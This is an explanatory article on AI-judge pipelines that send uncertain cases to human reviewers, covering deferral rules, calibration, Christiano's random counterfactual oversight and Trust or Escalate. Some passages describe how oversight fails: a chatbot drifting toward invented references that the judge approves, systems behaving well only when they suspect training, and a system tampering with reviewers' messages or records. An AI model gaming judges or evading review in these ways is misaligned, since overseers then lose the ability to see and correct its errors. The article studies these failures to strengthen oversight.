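# Hybrid pipelines that send uncertain or contested cases from AI judges to humans

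## AI judges, routing rules and what makes a human an effective overseer

An AI judge is a model that labels, scores, ranks or approves outputs or actions in place of a person. Developers use AI judges to grade chatbot answers, and other organisations use them to mark essays or screen posts. Some pipelines leave every decision to the judge. A hybrid pipeline adds a routing rule, which sends a minority of cases, called flagged cases, to people. The judge's verdict stands on the rest without human review. Deferral means that the judge passes a case on instead of deciding it, and coverage is the share of cases it decides itself.

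A hybrid pipeline can produce better verdicts than either the AI judge or the person would alone. This does not guarantee that people stay in charge of the judge, because accuracy is an average over all cases, while oversight depends on whether anyone would notice if the judge went wrong.

### From human labels to AI labels

AI judges took over a job that people used to do in chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many of these choices so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer people picked. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers that score well. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, Nathan Lambert points out that the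 winning answer only has to be better than the other one and may still be incorrect. Lambert puts a smaller contract for such labels at about $500,000.

AI feedback uses the same training process but replaces the human labeller with a model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave a language model instructions, a text and two candidate summaries, and recorded the probability it assigned to answering "1" or "2". They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the model tended to favour one position, then trained the reward model on the averaged preferences. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of a baseline model not trained on preferences 71% of the time, against 73% for summaries from a model trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two tied when compared directly, and the AI labels cost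 less than a tenth as much as the human ones.

The price gap has since widened. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs one to ten dollars or more and an AI label under one cent, and says AI feedback has become the default. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, and outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI data behind the latest models. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Noise averages out over thousands of labels but bias does not, so a judge with a steady bias looks reliable to anyone who checks only its consistency.

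*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges across about 541,000 judgments. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the objectively correct answer 96% of the time on the JudgeBench benchmark. On MT-Bench, it matched human experts' preferences 85% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, and the 85% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges do even worse where experts themselves find quality hard to verify. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

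### Four grounds for sending a case to a person

The most common routing rule flags cases where the AI judge has low confidence. The judge gives each verdict a score meant to estimate the chance that it is right, and the rule flags every verdict that scores below a threshold. The threshold can be a guess, or it can carry a statistical guarantee, as in the Trust or Escalate method.

A pipeline can use disagreement to find uncertain cases even when judges don't state their confidence. It runs several judges, or one judge several times, and flags the cases on which the verdicts split. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, used this method to label their own test set. They combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 judge designs, and had each design mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as right or wrong.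 All 60 agreed on 429 answers, and at least 90% agreed on another 124. The researchers labelled the remaining 47 (about 8%) by hand. For the rest, they took the majority verdict as correct, even though at least 54 designs could have shared the same error. The 96.5% average accuracy they report therefore partly measures the judges against their own verdicts.

Repeated runs of a single judge are even weaker evidence. Norman and colleagues found that two widely used judges gave almost the same verdicts every time, yet heavily favoured answers because of their position. Swapping the order of the answers exposes this bias, but doesn't help with biases that have no such obvious test.

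A pipeline can send high-stakes cases to people however certain the AI judge is. *Synthetic Data*, Manning's summary of Lambert's chapter, describes the common strategy as sending hard or high-stakes items to humans and leaving routine volume to AI. People decide in advance which categories of case count as high-stakes, but a model may well do the sorting, and a high-stakes case that it misclassifies as routine never reaches a person.

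An appeal comes from outside the pipeline, when the person affected by a decision asks for a review. Appeals can therefore catch errors that every judge made with full confidence. But they catch only the errors that someone notices and has a reason to contest, and people seldom appeal mistakes in their favour.

### Two rules for deferring

The standard rule for low confidence goes back to Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, a paper on pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. Let $p(x)$ be the judge's chance of being right on case $x$, let $L$ be the cost of a wrong verdict, and let $c$ be the cost of a review. The judge should defer when its expected error cost exceeds the cost of the review:

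$$(1 - p(x))\,L > c$$

This is the same as deferring whenever $p(x)$ falls below $1 - c/L$. If a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 90%.

The formula contains nothing about the reviewer. A review has a fixed price, as if people were always right, or at least equally reliable on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and named the result learning to defer. Write $h(x)$ for the person's chance of being right on the same case. The judge should now defer only when

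$$(1 - p(x))\,L > (1 - h(x))\,L + c$$

or, rearranged, when $h(x) - p(x) > c/L$. The review has to improve the odds by enough to pay for itself. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that this rule is optimal when one classifier can hand over to another at a fixed cost. If reviews are free, it reduces to a condition that Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived: defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. Versions with several experts follow the same logic. In the form that Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, start from, each case goes to whoever has the lowest expected loss plus consultation fee.

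Suppose a moderation team loses $20 on every wrong verdict and pays $2 for every human review. Post A is in a dialect that the reviewer reads badly. The AI judge has a 70% chance of being right about it, and the reviewer has a 60% chance. The judge's expected errors cost $6, which is more than the $2 fee, so Chow's rule sends the post to the reviewer. Learning to defer also counts the reviewer's expected errors, which cost $8 and bring the total for review to $10, so it leaves the post with the judge. Post B refers to a local event that the reviewer knows well, and the chances of being right are 80% for the judge and 98% for the reviewer. Leaving it to the judge would cost $4, and sending it to the reviewer would cost $2.40 including the fee, so both rules send it.

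If the reviewer has time for only one post, a queue ordered by confidence puts post A first, and the two posts together cost 14 dollars. They would cost 10 dollars with no reviewer, and 8.40 dollars if the reviewer checked post B instead.

Madras and colleagues give a medical version of post A. A model has low confidence when diagnosing non-pigmented melanoma, but the doctor is even worse at spotting it, so the model should still decide. According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, routing cases by the model's confidence alone is good enough when the second decision-maker is equally reliable on every case. It can fail when the second decision-maker is a specialist, when the correct labels are themselves noisy, or when the cases in use differ from those in training.

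Learning to defer requires an estimate of $h(x)$. Mozannar and Sontag assume a sample of the expert's past decisions on cases with known answers, but contested cases may have no such answers. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined ratings of commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes. On nearly half of the messages, six human raters' scores differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. Judges can look better than people on such items, but selecting items for disagreement can produce that result by itself. The items count as contested because these particular raters disagreed on them, so the selection lowers the raters' measured agreement without putting an outside scorer at the same disadvantage. When the researchers put a human rater in the judge's place on contested code summaries, the human showed the same apparent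 advantage. Without such a control, a team estimating $h(x)$ from disputed cases could too easily conclude that its reviewers were no use on them.

Since the reviewer's probability of being correct, $h(x)$, cannot exceed 1, learning to defer sends the reviewer only cases that Chow's rule would also send at the same costs, and it may send fewer. If the judge is at least as accurate as the reviewer on every case, learning to defer sends the reviewer nothing. That is the right choice for accuracy, but it leaves the judge without a human overseer.

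### Calibration and the confident error

Both rules need the true probability $p(x)$, but a working pipeline has only the judge's stated confidence. A judge is calibrated when the two match, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

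The worst case for oversight is a wrong verdict given with high confidence, because a confidence-based rule does not flag it. The table shows 1,000 invented cases under a rule that flags every verdict with confidence below 90%.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Errors if the judge is calibrated | Errors if it is overconfident | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 12 | 48 | verdict stands |
| 92% | 200 | 16 | 32 | verdict stands |
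| 80% | 120 | 24 | 36 | person |
| 60% | 80 | 32 | 40 | person |
| Total | 1,000 | 84 | 156 | |

Reviewers see 200 cases with either judge. Even with the calibrated judge, they catch at most 56 of 84 errors, because the other 28 are in cases they never see. The overconfident judge makes 156 errors, and 80 of them are in cases that no one reviews. Reviewers would find the overconfident judge wrong somewhat more often on the flagged cases, but they cannot learn from those cases how it does on the other 800. They could find out with a random audit, in which people review cases drawn by chance, whatever the judge's confidence. A draw of 100 unflagged cases would turn up about ten errors, compared with the three or four implied by the judge's stated confidence.

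Some current AI judges tend to be overconfident. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had AI judges repeat clinical specialists' comparison of medical answers. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on which system was best, but reported more lopsided wins. GPT-5.5 also favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists' on average. A lopsided score is a less precise sign of overconfidence than a miscalibrated probability, but a rule that flags only close calls would miss both.

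### Who is overseeing whom

The case for triage is strong because human time is scarce and random review would waste most of it on cases the judge gets right. In the table, reviewing 200 flagged cases uncovers 76 of the overconfident judge's errors, while reviewing 200 random cases would uncover about 31. In training, too, choosing where to use human attention seems to matter more than simply adding it. Lee and colleagues saw no gain over human labels alone when they combined human and AI labels, whereas later work cited by Lambert found the best mix by sending the hard items to people and most of the rest to AI.

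The objection to routing cases by the judge's confidence is that the judge being overseen determines which cases its overseers see. If it is confident about a type of case it gets wrong, the cases that would reveal the problem stay out of the queue. A shrinking queue may mean that the judge has improved, or that its confidence has risen without any gain in accuracy. The people reviewing the queue cannot tell which, so they may learn little about the judge however carefully they work.

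So a count of human reviews settles very little. A person is an effective overseer to the extent that the judge's errors, including the confident ones, have a fair chance of reaching them, and that what they decide has some effect beyond the single case. Four questions bring this out, and they apply to every pipeline in the sections that follow:

1. Who decides what the person sees? It may be the judge's own confidence, a list that people wrote, chance, or someone who appeals. The question also covers how the case looks on arrival. A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict first may slip into over-reliance, following the AI into an error they would not have made alone.
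2. What share of the judge's errors reaches a person? For the overconfident judge in the table it is 76 out of 156. The share of flagged cases that turn out to be errors is much easier to measure and answers a different question.
3. Can the person's verdict change the judge or the routing rule? A correction may repair one case and go no further, or it may enter the judge's training data or move the threshold.
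4. Does anyone check the unflagged cases? Without such a check the second question has no answer, because nobody knows how many errors there were. Random review is the plainest way to do it, and in a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano it is how the human gets consulted in the first place.

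## Christiano's proposal: consult a person at random

The familiar options for a machine that trades assets or operates heavy equipment are to let it run unsupervised, have it do only what a person tells it, or let it act while a person watches and steps in when necessary. Paul Christiano proposed a fourth in a blog post preserved as Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. The system asks a person only very rarely, and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for work on the idea.

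The procedure has four steps:

1. The system reaches a decision that calls for human judgment, such as whether to buy an asset.
2. It flips a biased coin that rarely comes up heads. Christiano's example is 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 flips.
3. On heads, it gives a person the relevant context and asks for their judgment, which can arrive long after the decision. On tails, it asks nobody.
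4. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and it acts on that prediction.

The person therefore never decides a case, even when the system consults them about it. In effect, the predictor is an AI judge with 100% coverage, and the system uses the human answers to train and evaluate it.

Over a million decisions, the coin comes up heads about ten times, and the system makes the rest without asking anyone. If a careful review takes an hour, the ten reviews take ten hours. Reviewing every decision would take a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work. Christiano thought the time saved could go into better reviews, since nobody is waiting for the answer. The reviewer could even be a group, up to what the post calls "democracy-in-the-loop".

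Christiano proposes predicting a person's judgment instead of writing down a rule because nobody can list every exception to a rule in advance. His example is a rule to buy any asset whose price should be higher tomorrow, which goes wrong if the asset gets frozen or if the purchase is illegal or unethical. A good enough predictor of human judgment would identify the cases a person would have objected to.

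### Why the choice has to be unpredictable

Developers usually label a set of examples, train a model on them and then deploy it. The model can fail later because the world has changed, or because it learned a pattern that held only in the training examples. Christiano's remedy, described in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, is counterfactual oversight, in which people label a random subset of the cases that come up in use and the system keeps training on them. The random choice comes after the system has acted, so any case could become a training case.

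Let $B$ be the event that a person would reject the decision, and let $R$ be the event that a person reviews it. If the coin flip is independent of the case and of what the system did, then

$$P(B \mid R) = P(B \mid \text{not } R)$$

Because cases are selected for review at random, the error rate is the same in reviewed and unreviewed cases, apart from chance variation. This holds for every type of case, including types nobody thought to look for. To behave well under review and badly elsewhere, the system would have to predict which cases will be selected.

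The same reasoning applies to training. If people review a share $r$ of decisions and give each a score, the system's expected training signal is $r$ times the average score they would give to all its decisions. The behaviour that scores best on reviewed cases therefore also scores best overall. Christiano presented this as a formal guarantee that a learner that behaves well on the training data must behave well in use. He thought the full version would usually be overkill, and doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick the cases.

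The guarantee concerns averages, so it doesn't ensure that any single decision is correct, and ten reviews are too few to measure an error rate very precisely. Larger samples can give a precise measurement, and reviewers of US food assistance payments use them to estimate total errors. Even at a tiny rate, random selection makes confident errors as likely to reach a person as hesitant ones, although at 0.001% only one error in 100,000 does.

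*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) adds that the reviewer may see the question but must not see the system's answer until they have given their own. Otherwise the system's prediction could become self-fulfilling by influencing the label. The same precaution would protect against over-reliance on the system.

### Training against a predictable flag

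A confidence-based routing rule lacks this protection. Its flag depends on the output, so training can move a system towards outputs that the rule does not flag.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot with an AI judge. The judge awards one point for each answer it approves, but a person decides whenever the judge's confidence is below 90%. The chatbot can give a plain answer or one that cites an invented reference. The judge's confidence is below 90% on the plain answers, but it approves the ones with references with high confidence.

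| | Plain answer | Answer with invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's confidence | 70% | 97% |
| Who awards the point | person | judge |
| Share a person would approve | 70% | 20% |
| Average points under this rule | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Average points if people score a random sample and only their scores count | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Under the confidence rule, the chatbot is rewarded for inventing references. Suppose it invents them in 10% of answers at the start of training and in 90% at the end. Its average score rises from 0.73 to 0.97, and the share of answers sent to people falls from 90% to 10%. The developer could easily take both changes for progress, but the share of answers that people would approve drops from 65% to 25%.

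This can happen even if the chatbot doesn't understand the routing rule. Training strengthens whatever scores well, and bad answers score well only where nobody flags them, so the chatbot drifts away from the flagged outputs, which are the ones humans judge.

Mixing a few random reviews into the judge's scores would not fix this. If people scored a random 1% of answers and the confidence rule handled the rest, invented references would still average 0.992 points. The developer has to use the random reviews to retrain the judge, or train the chatbot on the human scores alone.

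Real training runs show the same pressure on AI judges, though these runs had no routing rule. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B to write short stories and used the same model as the judge. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for a human expert. The expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps, and the judge and expert agreed less as training went on. When the researchers repeatedly retrained the judge on the expert's written feedback about the latest stories, the writing model improved as much as it did when the expert scored everything, with a third as many expert reviews.

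Ye and Benton also tested which stories the expert should comment on. One method chose the stories where the judge's repeated grades varied most, and another chose those where the judge and expert disagreed most. Neither improved the judge more than picking at random. The test was small, with only a handful of stories selected by each method from a pool of about 100 to put into the judge's instructions.

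There is good evidence for selecting cases by uncertainty rather than at random. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a small reward model compare pairs of answers and pass the uncertain pairs to a stronger AI judge, DeepSeek-R1. Their measure of uncertainty reflects how far a pair lies from the reward model's training data. On the RewardBench benchmark, passing on the most uncertain 24% of pairs gave 90.6% accuracy, compared with 88.2% when the same number of pairs was chosen at random. Chatbots trained with the uncertainty rule also did somewhat better on most tests than those trained with random routing.

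The two findings are compatible because Xu and colleagues measured whether a flag leads to better verdicts on the cases at hand, while Ye and Benton measured whether the judge learns more from flagged cases. Even a useful flag can miss many errors. On the hard part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge prefers good content to attractive style, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to 65.3% at a setting that sent 44% of the whole benchmark to DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 reached 78.9% when it judged every pair, and the 13.6-point difference came from pairs that the rule didn't flag.

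### Rare disasters

The main weakness of random review is that it seldom finds rare errors. If a share $q$ of decisions is bad and people review $n$ decisions at random, the chance that they see no bad ones is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If one decision in a thousand is bad, the chance that 1,000 random reviews find no bad decisions is about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 reviews. At Christiano's review rate of 0.001%, a million decisions would include 1,000 bad ones but get only ten reviews, and the chance that all ten miss the bad decisions is 99%.

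Christiano recognizes this problem in *Handling adversarial errors*, on Arbital. He calculates that if people review 1% of decisions, a system that keeps making the same mistake will on average make 99 bad decisions before the one that gets corrected. If they review 0.001%, it will make 99,999. He calls this the biggest reason to review a significant share of decisions, and he suggests focusing on the cases most likely to be surprising.

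Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* describes a harsher version of the problem. A system answers 100,000 questions a day, a person can answer only one of them, and a day counts as bad if even one prediction is unacceptable. Under Christiano's assumptions about how quickly the system learns, choosing the person's question at random could lead to a million bad days, which is more than 2,700 years.

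A good flag catches far more errors of this kind than random review does. If 1,000 of a million decisions are disastrous and staff can review 5,000, random review would find about five of the disasters. A flag that picked out 5,000 suspicious cases and caught 80% of the disasters would find 800.

The flag misses the other 200, however, and a random audit might miss them too. If people reviewed 3,000 of the unflagged cases at random, they would have about a 55% chance of finding none of the 200. The audit is much better at finding common errors. If the judge were confidently wrong on 2% of unflagged cases, 300 random reviews would almost certainly reveal the problem. The two methods complement each other, but both can miss rare errors that the flag doesn't catch.

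One way to flag cases for human review is to compare several predictors. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* considers a set in which one predictor is known to be good but nobody knows which. Christiano proposes asking a person the questions on which the predictors disagree. This works because a bad answer must differ from the good predictor's answer, so it always produces a disagreement. Panels of AI judges don't provide this assurance, since all the judges may make the same error.

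Christiano could not extend the method to a single opaque model. Having the model pick the questions it will answer badly is not enough, because even a good predictor would get some of those wrong. Only the questions where the model has something to learn are worth a person's time, and Christiano found no clear way to identify them from outside the model.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that random questions and flags can work together. Their agent faces a series of situations, any of which could end in irreparable harm, and it can ask a mentor what to do. They assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Under this assumption alone, an agent that asks less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their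 algorithm avoids this result when the mentor's behaviour is also simple enough to learn.

The algorithm has the agent ask its mentor for help with a fixed probability at each step, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes. The agent also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent now plans to take, which limits how much harm each mistake can do. Over time, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps with a question fall to zero. This second trigger depends on distance from past cases instead of the agent's confidence, so an agent that is confident in an unfamiliar situation still has to ask.

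This safety can require many questions. When situations have many features, Plaut and colleagues' worst-case bound on the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of steps. With ten features and a million steps, the leading term is about 720,000 questions, before any constants. That is far more than ten questions per million, though practical systems might need far fewer than the bound.

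Another problem with Christiano's loop is that the review of a disastrous decision may come after the harm. His later post *Low-stakes alignment* describes when learning from ordinary decisions is enough. Any small number of decisions must have little effect, and retraining must be fast compared with the damage that bad decisions can do. The target is for total losses, compared with a well-behaved system, to grow no faster than the square root of the number of decisions. A hundred times as many decisions would then bring at most ten times the loss, but this limit offers little protection when one decision can be ruinous.

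For such cases, Christiano (2016), in *Learning with Catastrophes*, proposed looking for failures before they happen. A second AI system invents situations meant to make the first one fail, and a person, or a team of people and AI systems, decides whether the result would be catastrophic. Each failure goes into the training data, and the search starts again. Christiano did not think this could work on its own. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may find inputs that the search missed, and that a capable system may behave well when it suspects it is being trained.

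### Weak predictors, idle reviewers and uncooperative systems

The proposal depends on how well the AI predicts what a person would decide. Christiano argues that with a strong predictor, any failure is either a failed prediction or something that would also have gone wrong under human oversight. A weak predictor will make errors that a person actually in the loop would have caught. Still, he thought weak predictors might do better than people at decisions made quickly or under emotional pressure. He proposed testing this by recording the context of a decision, having people think it through at length, and seeing whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot better predicts their conclusion.

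The test is useful only if people's considered judgment is worth predicting, and some domains are too complex for people to reason about unaided. Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the summary of Christiano's grant project, lists this as one of two problems to solve, along with harm from wrong predictions.

Reviewers also need practice. Christiano points out that someone consulted once a century may have forgotten what they are supposed to do. He considered this a mild constraint because one person can oversee thousands of machines and so still review a few decisions a day. The constraint becomes more serious if the reviewers leave or can no longer judge the work, a limitation he acknowledges in Arbital's *Synthesizing training data*. He also notes there that the system can adapt quickly to new conditions only if people review often.

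In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano moves away from purely random choice because reviews take human time. He suggests concentrating on the most informative cases and training a second model to predict people's ratings, then using its predictions to train the first. This saves human time, but the second model puts an AI judge back between the person and the system, and choosing cases non-randomly removes the guarantee that reviewed and unreviewed cases are alike.

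Finally, the Arbital post on the loop says the system has to "go along with it". A capable system that tried to bypass people could interfere with the messages they receive or the code that acts on their answers. Christiano considers the predictor a minor addition to these weak points. The discussion under Dai's post shows why random review can't establish that a system will cooperate. One system might try to match the person's answer, while another might try to make the recorded error small by any available means. They behave identically in every reviewed case until the second gets a chance to tamper with the record, so telling them apart beforehand may require looking inside the models.

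## Trust or Escalate: an AI judge that abstains when unsure

A developer who uses a confidence threshold has to decide where to set it, and a judge's own confidence is a poor guide. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the threshold from a few hundred human labels, with a statistical guarantee on how often the verdicts that meet it will agree with people.

### The target

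The judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. Let $f(x)$ be its verdict on case $x$, $\text{conf}(x)$ its confidence, and $y$ the answer people prefer. In selective evaluation, the verdict stands if the confidence reaches a threshold $\lambda$, and otherwise the judge abstains. The user chooses a tolerance $\alpha$ for disagreement, and the method looks for a $\lambda$ such that

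$$P\big(f(x) = y \mid \text{conf}(x) \ge \lambda\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, people should agree with at least 90% of the accepted verdicts.

The method finds the threshold $\lambda$ with a calibration set, a random sample of cases that people have already labelled. An unlucky sample can make the judge look better than it is, so no method can guarantee meeting the target every time. The user therefore also chooses $\delta$, the highest acceptable chance of getting a threshold that misses the target. With $\delta = 0.1$, at most one calibration set in ten should produce such a threshold.

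### From high thresholds to low

For each candidate threshold, the method takes the $n$ calibration cases that the judge would accept and counts the $k$ on which the judge and the human label disagree. The empirical risk is simply $k/n$. Because a small sample can flatter the judge, the method compares the tolerance with an upper bound on the true risk instead:

$$\hat R^{+}(\lambda) = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

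Here $\text{Bin}(n, R)$ is the number of disagreements in $n$ cases if each case has probability $R$ of being a disagreement. The bound is the highest true disagreement rate at which the observed number of disagreements or fewer would occur with probability $\delta$.

Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1 and that the judge would accept 200 calibration cases. With 12 disagreements, the observed rate is 6%. If the true rate were 10%, there would be 20 disagreements on average, and the chance of 12 or fewer would be 3.2%. That is less than $\delta$, so the threshold passes, and the upper bound on the true rate is 8.8%. With 15 disagreements, the observed rate is 7.5%, but a judge with a true rate of 10% would have 15 or fewer 14.3% of the time. That is more than $\delta$, so the threshold fails, and the upper bound is 10.5%. The threshold can pass with at most 14 disagreements.

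The search starts at a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and works downwards. It stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds $\alpha$ and keeps the last one that passed. The table shows the end of a search on 500 invented calibration cases.

| Threshold | Cases accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 6.5% | passes |
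| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | passes, and the search keeps it |
| 0.85 | 280 | 25 | 8.9% | 11.5% | fails, and the search stops |

This judge would decide 40% of cases. A developer who looked only at observed rates would have carried on to 0.85 or below.

The fixed order matters because trying many thresholds and keeping the most generous one that passed would create many chances for a bad threshold to pass by luck. When the search stops at the first failure, it can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$.

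### Simulated Annotators

The search works with any confidence score, but the judge has to abstain more often if the score doesn't separate good verdicts from bad ones well. Jung and colleagues first tried two scores: the probability the model assigns to its verdict, and the number it gives when asked how sure it is. They measured each score's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the rate of agreement with people. The table gives this gap in percentage points, first for AlpacaEval (chatbot answers) and then for TL;DR (summaries).

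| Judge | Probability of verdict | Stated confidence | Simulated Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 21.7 / 19.6 | 21.5 / 19.4 | 9.5 / 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 29.3 / 22.8 | 30.6 / 21.1 | 5.8 / 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.4 / 30.6 | 41.4 / 33.5 | 7.5 / 10.3 |

The ordinary confidence scores were consistently too high. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority about as often as a typical human rater does, but its scores overstated how often it would agree.

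Simulated Annotators, the method in the last column, prompts the model with a few examples of one person's past choices to predict which answer that person would prefer. It repeats this for several people, usually five, and averages the probabilities to get a confidence, which is lower when the simulated raters disagree more. If the five simulated raters give answer A probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 50% and 30%, the verdict is A with a confidence of 70%.

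Much of the improvement doesn't depend on imitating real people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the choices in the examples with random ones, GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on AlpacaEval still fell from 21.7 points to 11.3, compared with 9.5 using real choices. On TL;DR, it fell from 19.6 to 7.9 with random choices and to 3.9 with real ones. The five simulated raters are also all the same model, so they can share its biases.

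### A cascade of judges

In "Trust or Escalate", escalating means passing a case to a stronger AI model. A cheap model judges each case first. If its confidence is too low, a stronger model judges the case, and if the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the case gets no verdict. People label the calibration set but don't decide any new cases, although a pipeline could easily send people the cases on which the last model abstains.

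Each judge in the cascade needs its own threshold. The method sets it using only the calibration cases on which all earlier judges abstained, because those are the kind of cases the judge will receive. It also divides $\delta$ equally between the judges, so that their chances of a bad threshold add up to no more than $\delta$. With three judges and $\delta = 0.1$, each gets 3.3%. In the example with 200 accepted cases, a threshold would then pass with 12 disagreements but fail with 13.

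The experiments used a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, in that order, all models from 2023 and 2024. Jung and colleagues repeated each test 1,000 times, randomly splitting the cases into calibration and test sets each time. On TL;DR, with a 90% target and 500 calibration cases, the cascade covered 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of runs, which is consistent with $\delta = 0.1$. When GPT-4-turbo judged every case, it did not meet the target in any run.

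Two simpler rules that don't use the upper bound met the target in fewer than half of runs. Trusting GPT-4-turbo whenever it reported at least 90% confidence covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42.0% of runs. Choosing GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the observed disagreement rate covered 57.7% of cases and met the target in 47.5% of runs. The cascade's coverage was two percentage points lower than the second rule's, but it met the target nearly twice as often.

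On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human label 77.8% of the time when it judged every case. The cascade judged 79.1% of cases and agreed with the human label on more than 80% of them. The two cheaper models gave 88.1% of those verdicts. With five simulated raters at every step, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once per case, but about 43% less than asking it five times. With one simulated rater, it covered almost as many cases and cost about a third less than asking GPT-4-turbo once.

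The judges tended to abstain where people also disagreed. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human ratings for each of 600 Chatbot Arena cases. On average, 90% of raters sided with the majority on accepted cases and 82% on abstained ones. Differences in length or wording between the two answers did not explain the abstentions. The judges seemed to be detecting real ambiguity, which supports the confidence score. A human reviewer would therefore also be less likely to match the majority opinion on abstained cases than on accepted ones.

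### An average over familiar cases

The guarantee applies to the average over accepted cases, not to any particular verdict or type of case. Suppose the judge accepts 10,000 cases, of which 500 are in a dialect it reads badly. If it is wrong on 60% of those and 5% of the rest, it makes 775 errors, an error rate of 7.75%. It therefore meets the 90% target even though most of its verdicts on the dialect are wrong.

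Agreeing with people is also different from being right. On TL;DR the human label is the majority's choice, and on Chatbot Arena it is a single person's. Jung and colleagues give an example of an accepted TL;DR case that had the support of only 60% of raters. If most people prefer a fluent answer that contains a mistake, a judge that also prefers it counts as correct.

A larger gap for oversight is that the guarantee limits the error rate among accepted verdicts, but not the share of all errors that people never see. If the judge is accurate enough on average, the method can accept every case. This happened when Jung and colleagues set a target of 70% agreement on Chatbot Arena. Agreement averaged 73.4% and the guarantee held in all 1,000 runs, yet more than a quarter of the verdicts disagreed with the human label and the method flagged none of them.

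A stricter target still leaves people with a lot of work and allows many errors. Jung and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a developer who has a million pairs of answers to compare. At the coverage they measured on TL;DR, the judges would decide 557,000 pairs and could disagree with people on 55,700 of them and still meet the 90% target. People would have to decide the other 443,000, which would take about 7,400 hours at one minute each.

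The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. With an 85% target, the method still succeeded in 91.0% of runs, but coverage was 55.4%, down from 63.2% without the change.

Larger changes in the data can break the guarantee. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of high-to-low search to set thresholds for small models that choose from a list of options, with a tolerance of 10% wrong among accepted answers. They tested each model on nine datasets that differed from the calibration data, with three training runs each, for 27 tests per model. When confidence was the probability of the chosen option, a model with 0.6 billion parameters exceeded the tolerance in 15 tests, and its accepted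 answers were wrong 16% of the time on average. A model with 4 billion parameters exceeded it in 5. A confidence score trained to predict errors, which also used the number of options and the gap between the top two, reduced the failures to 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger one.

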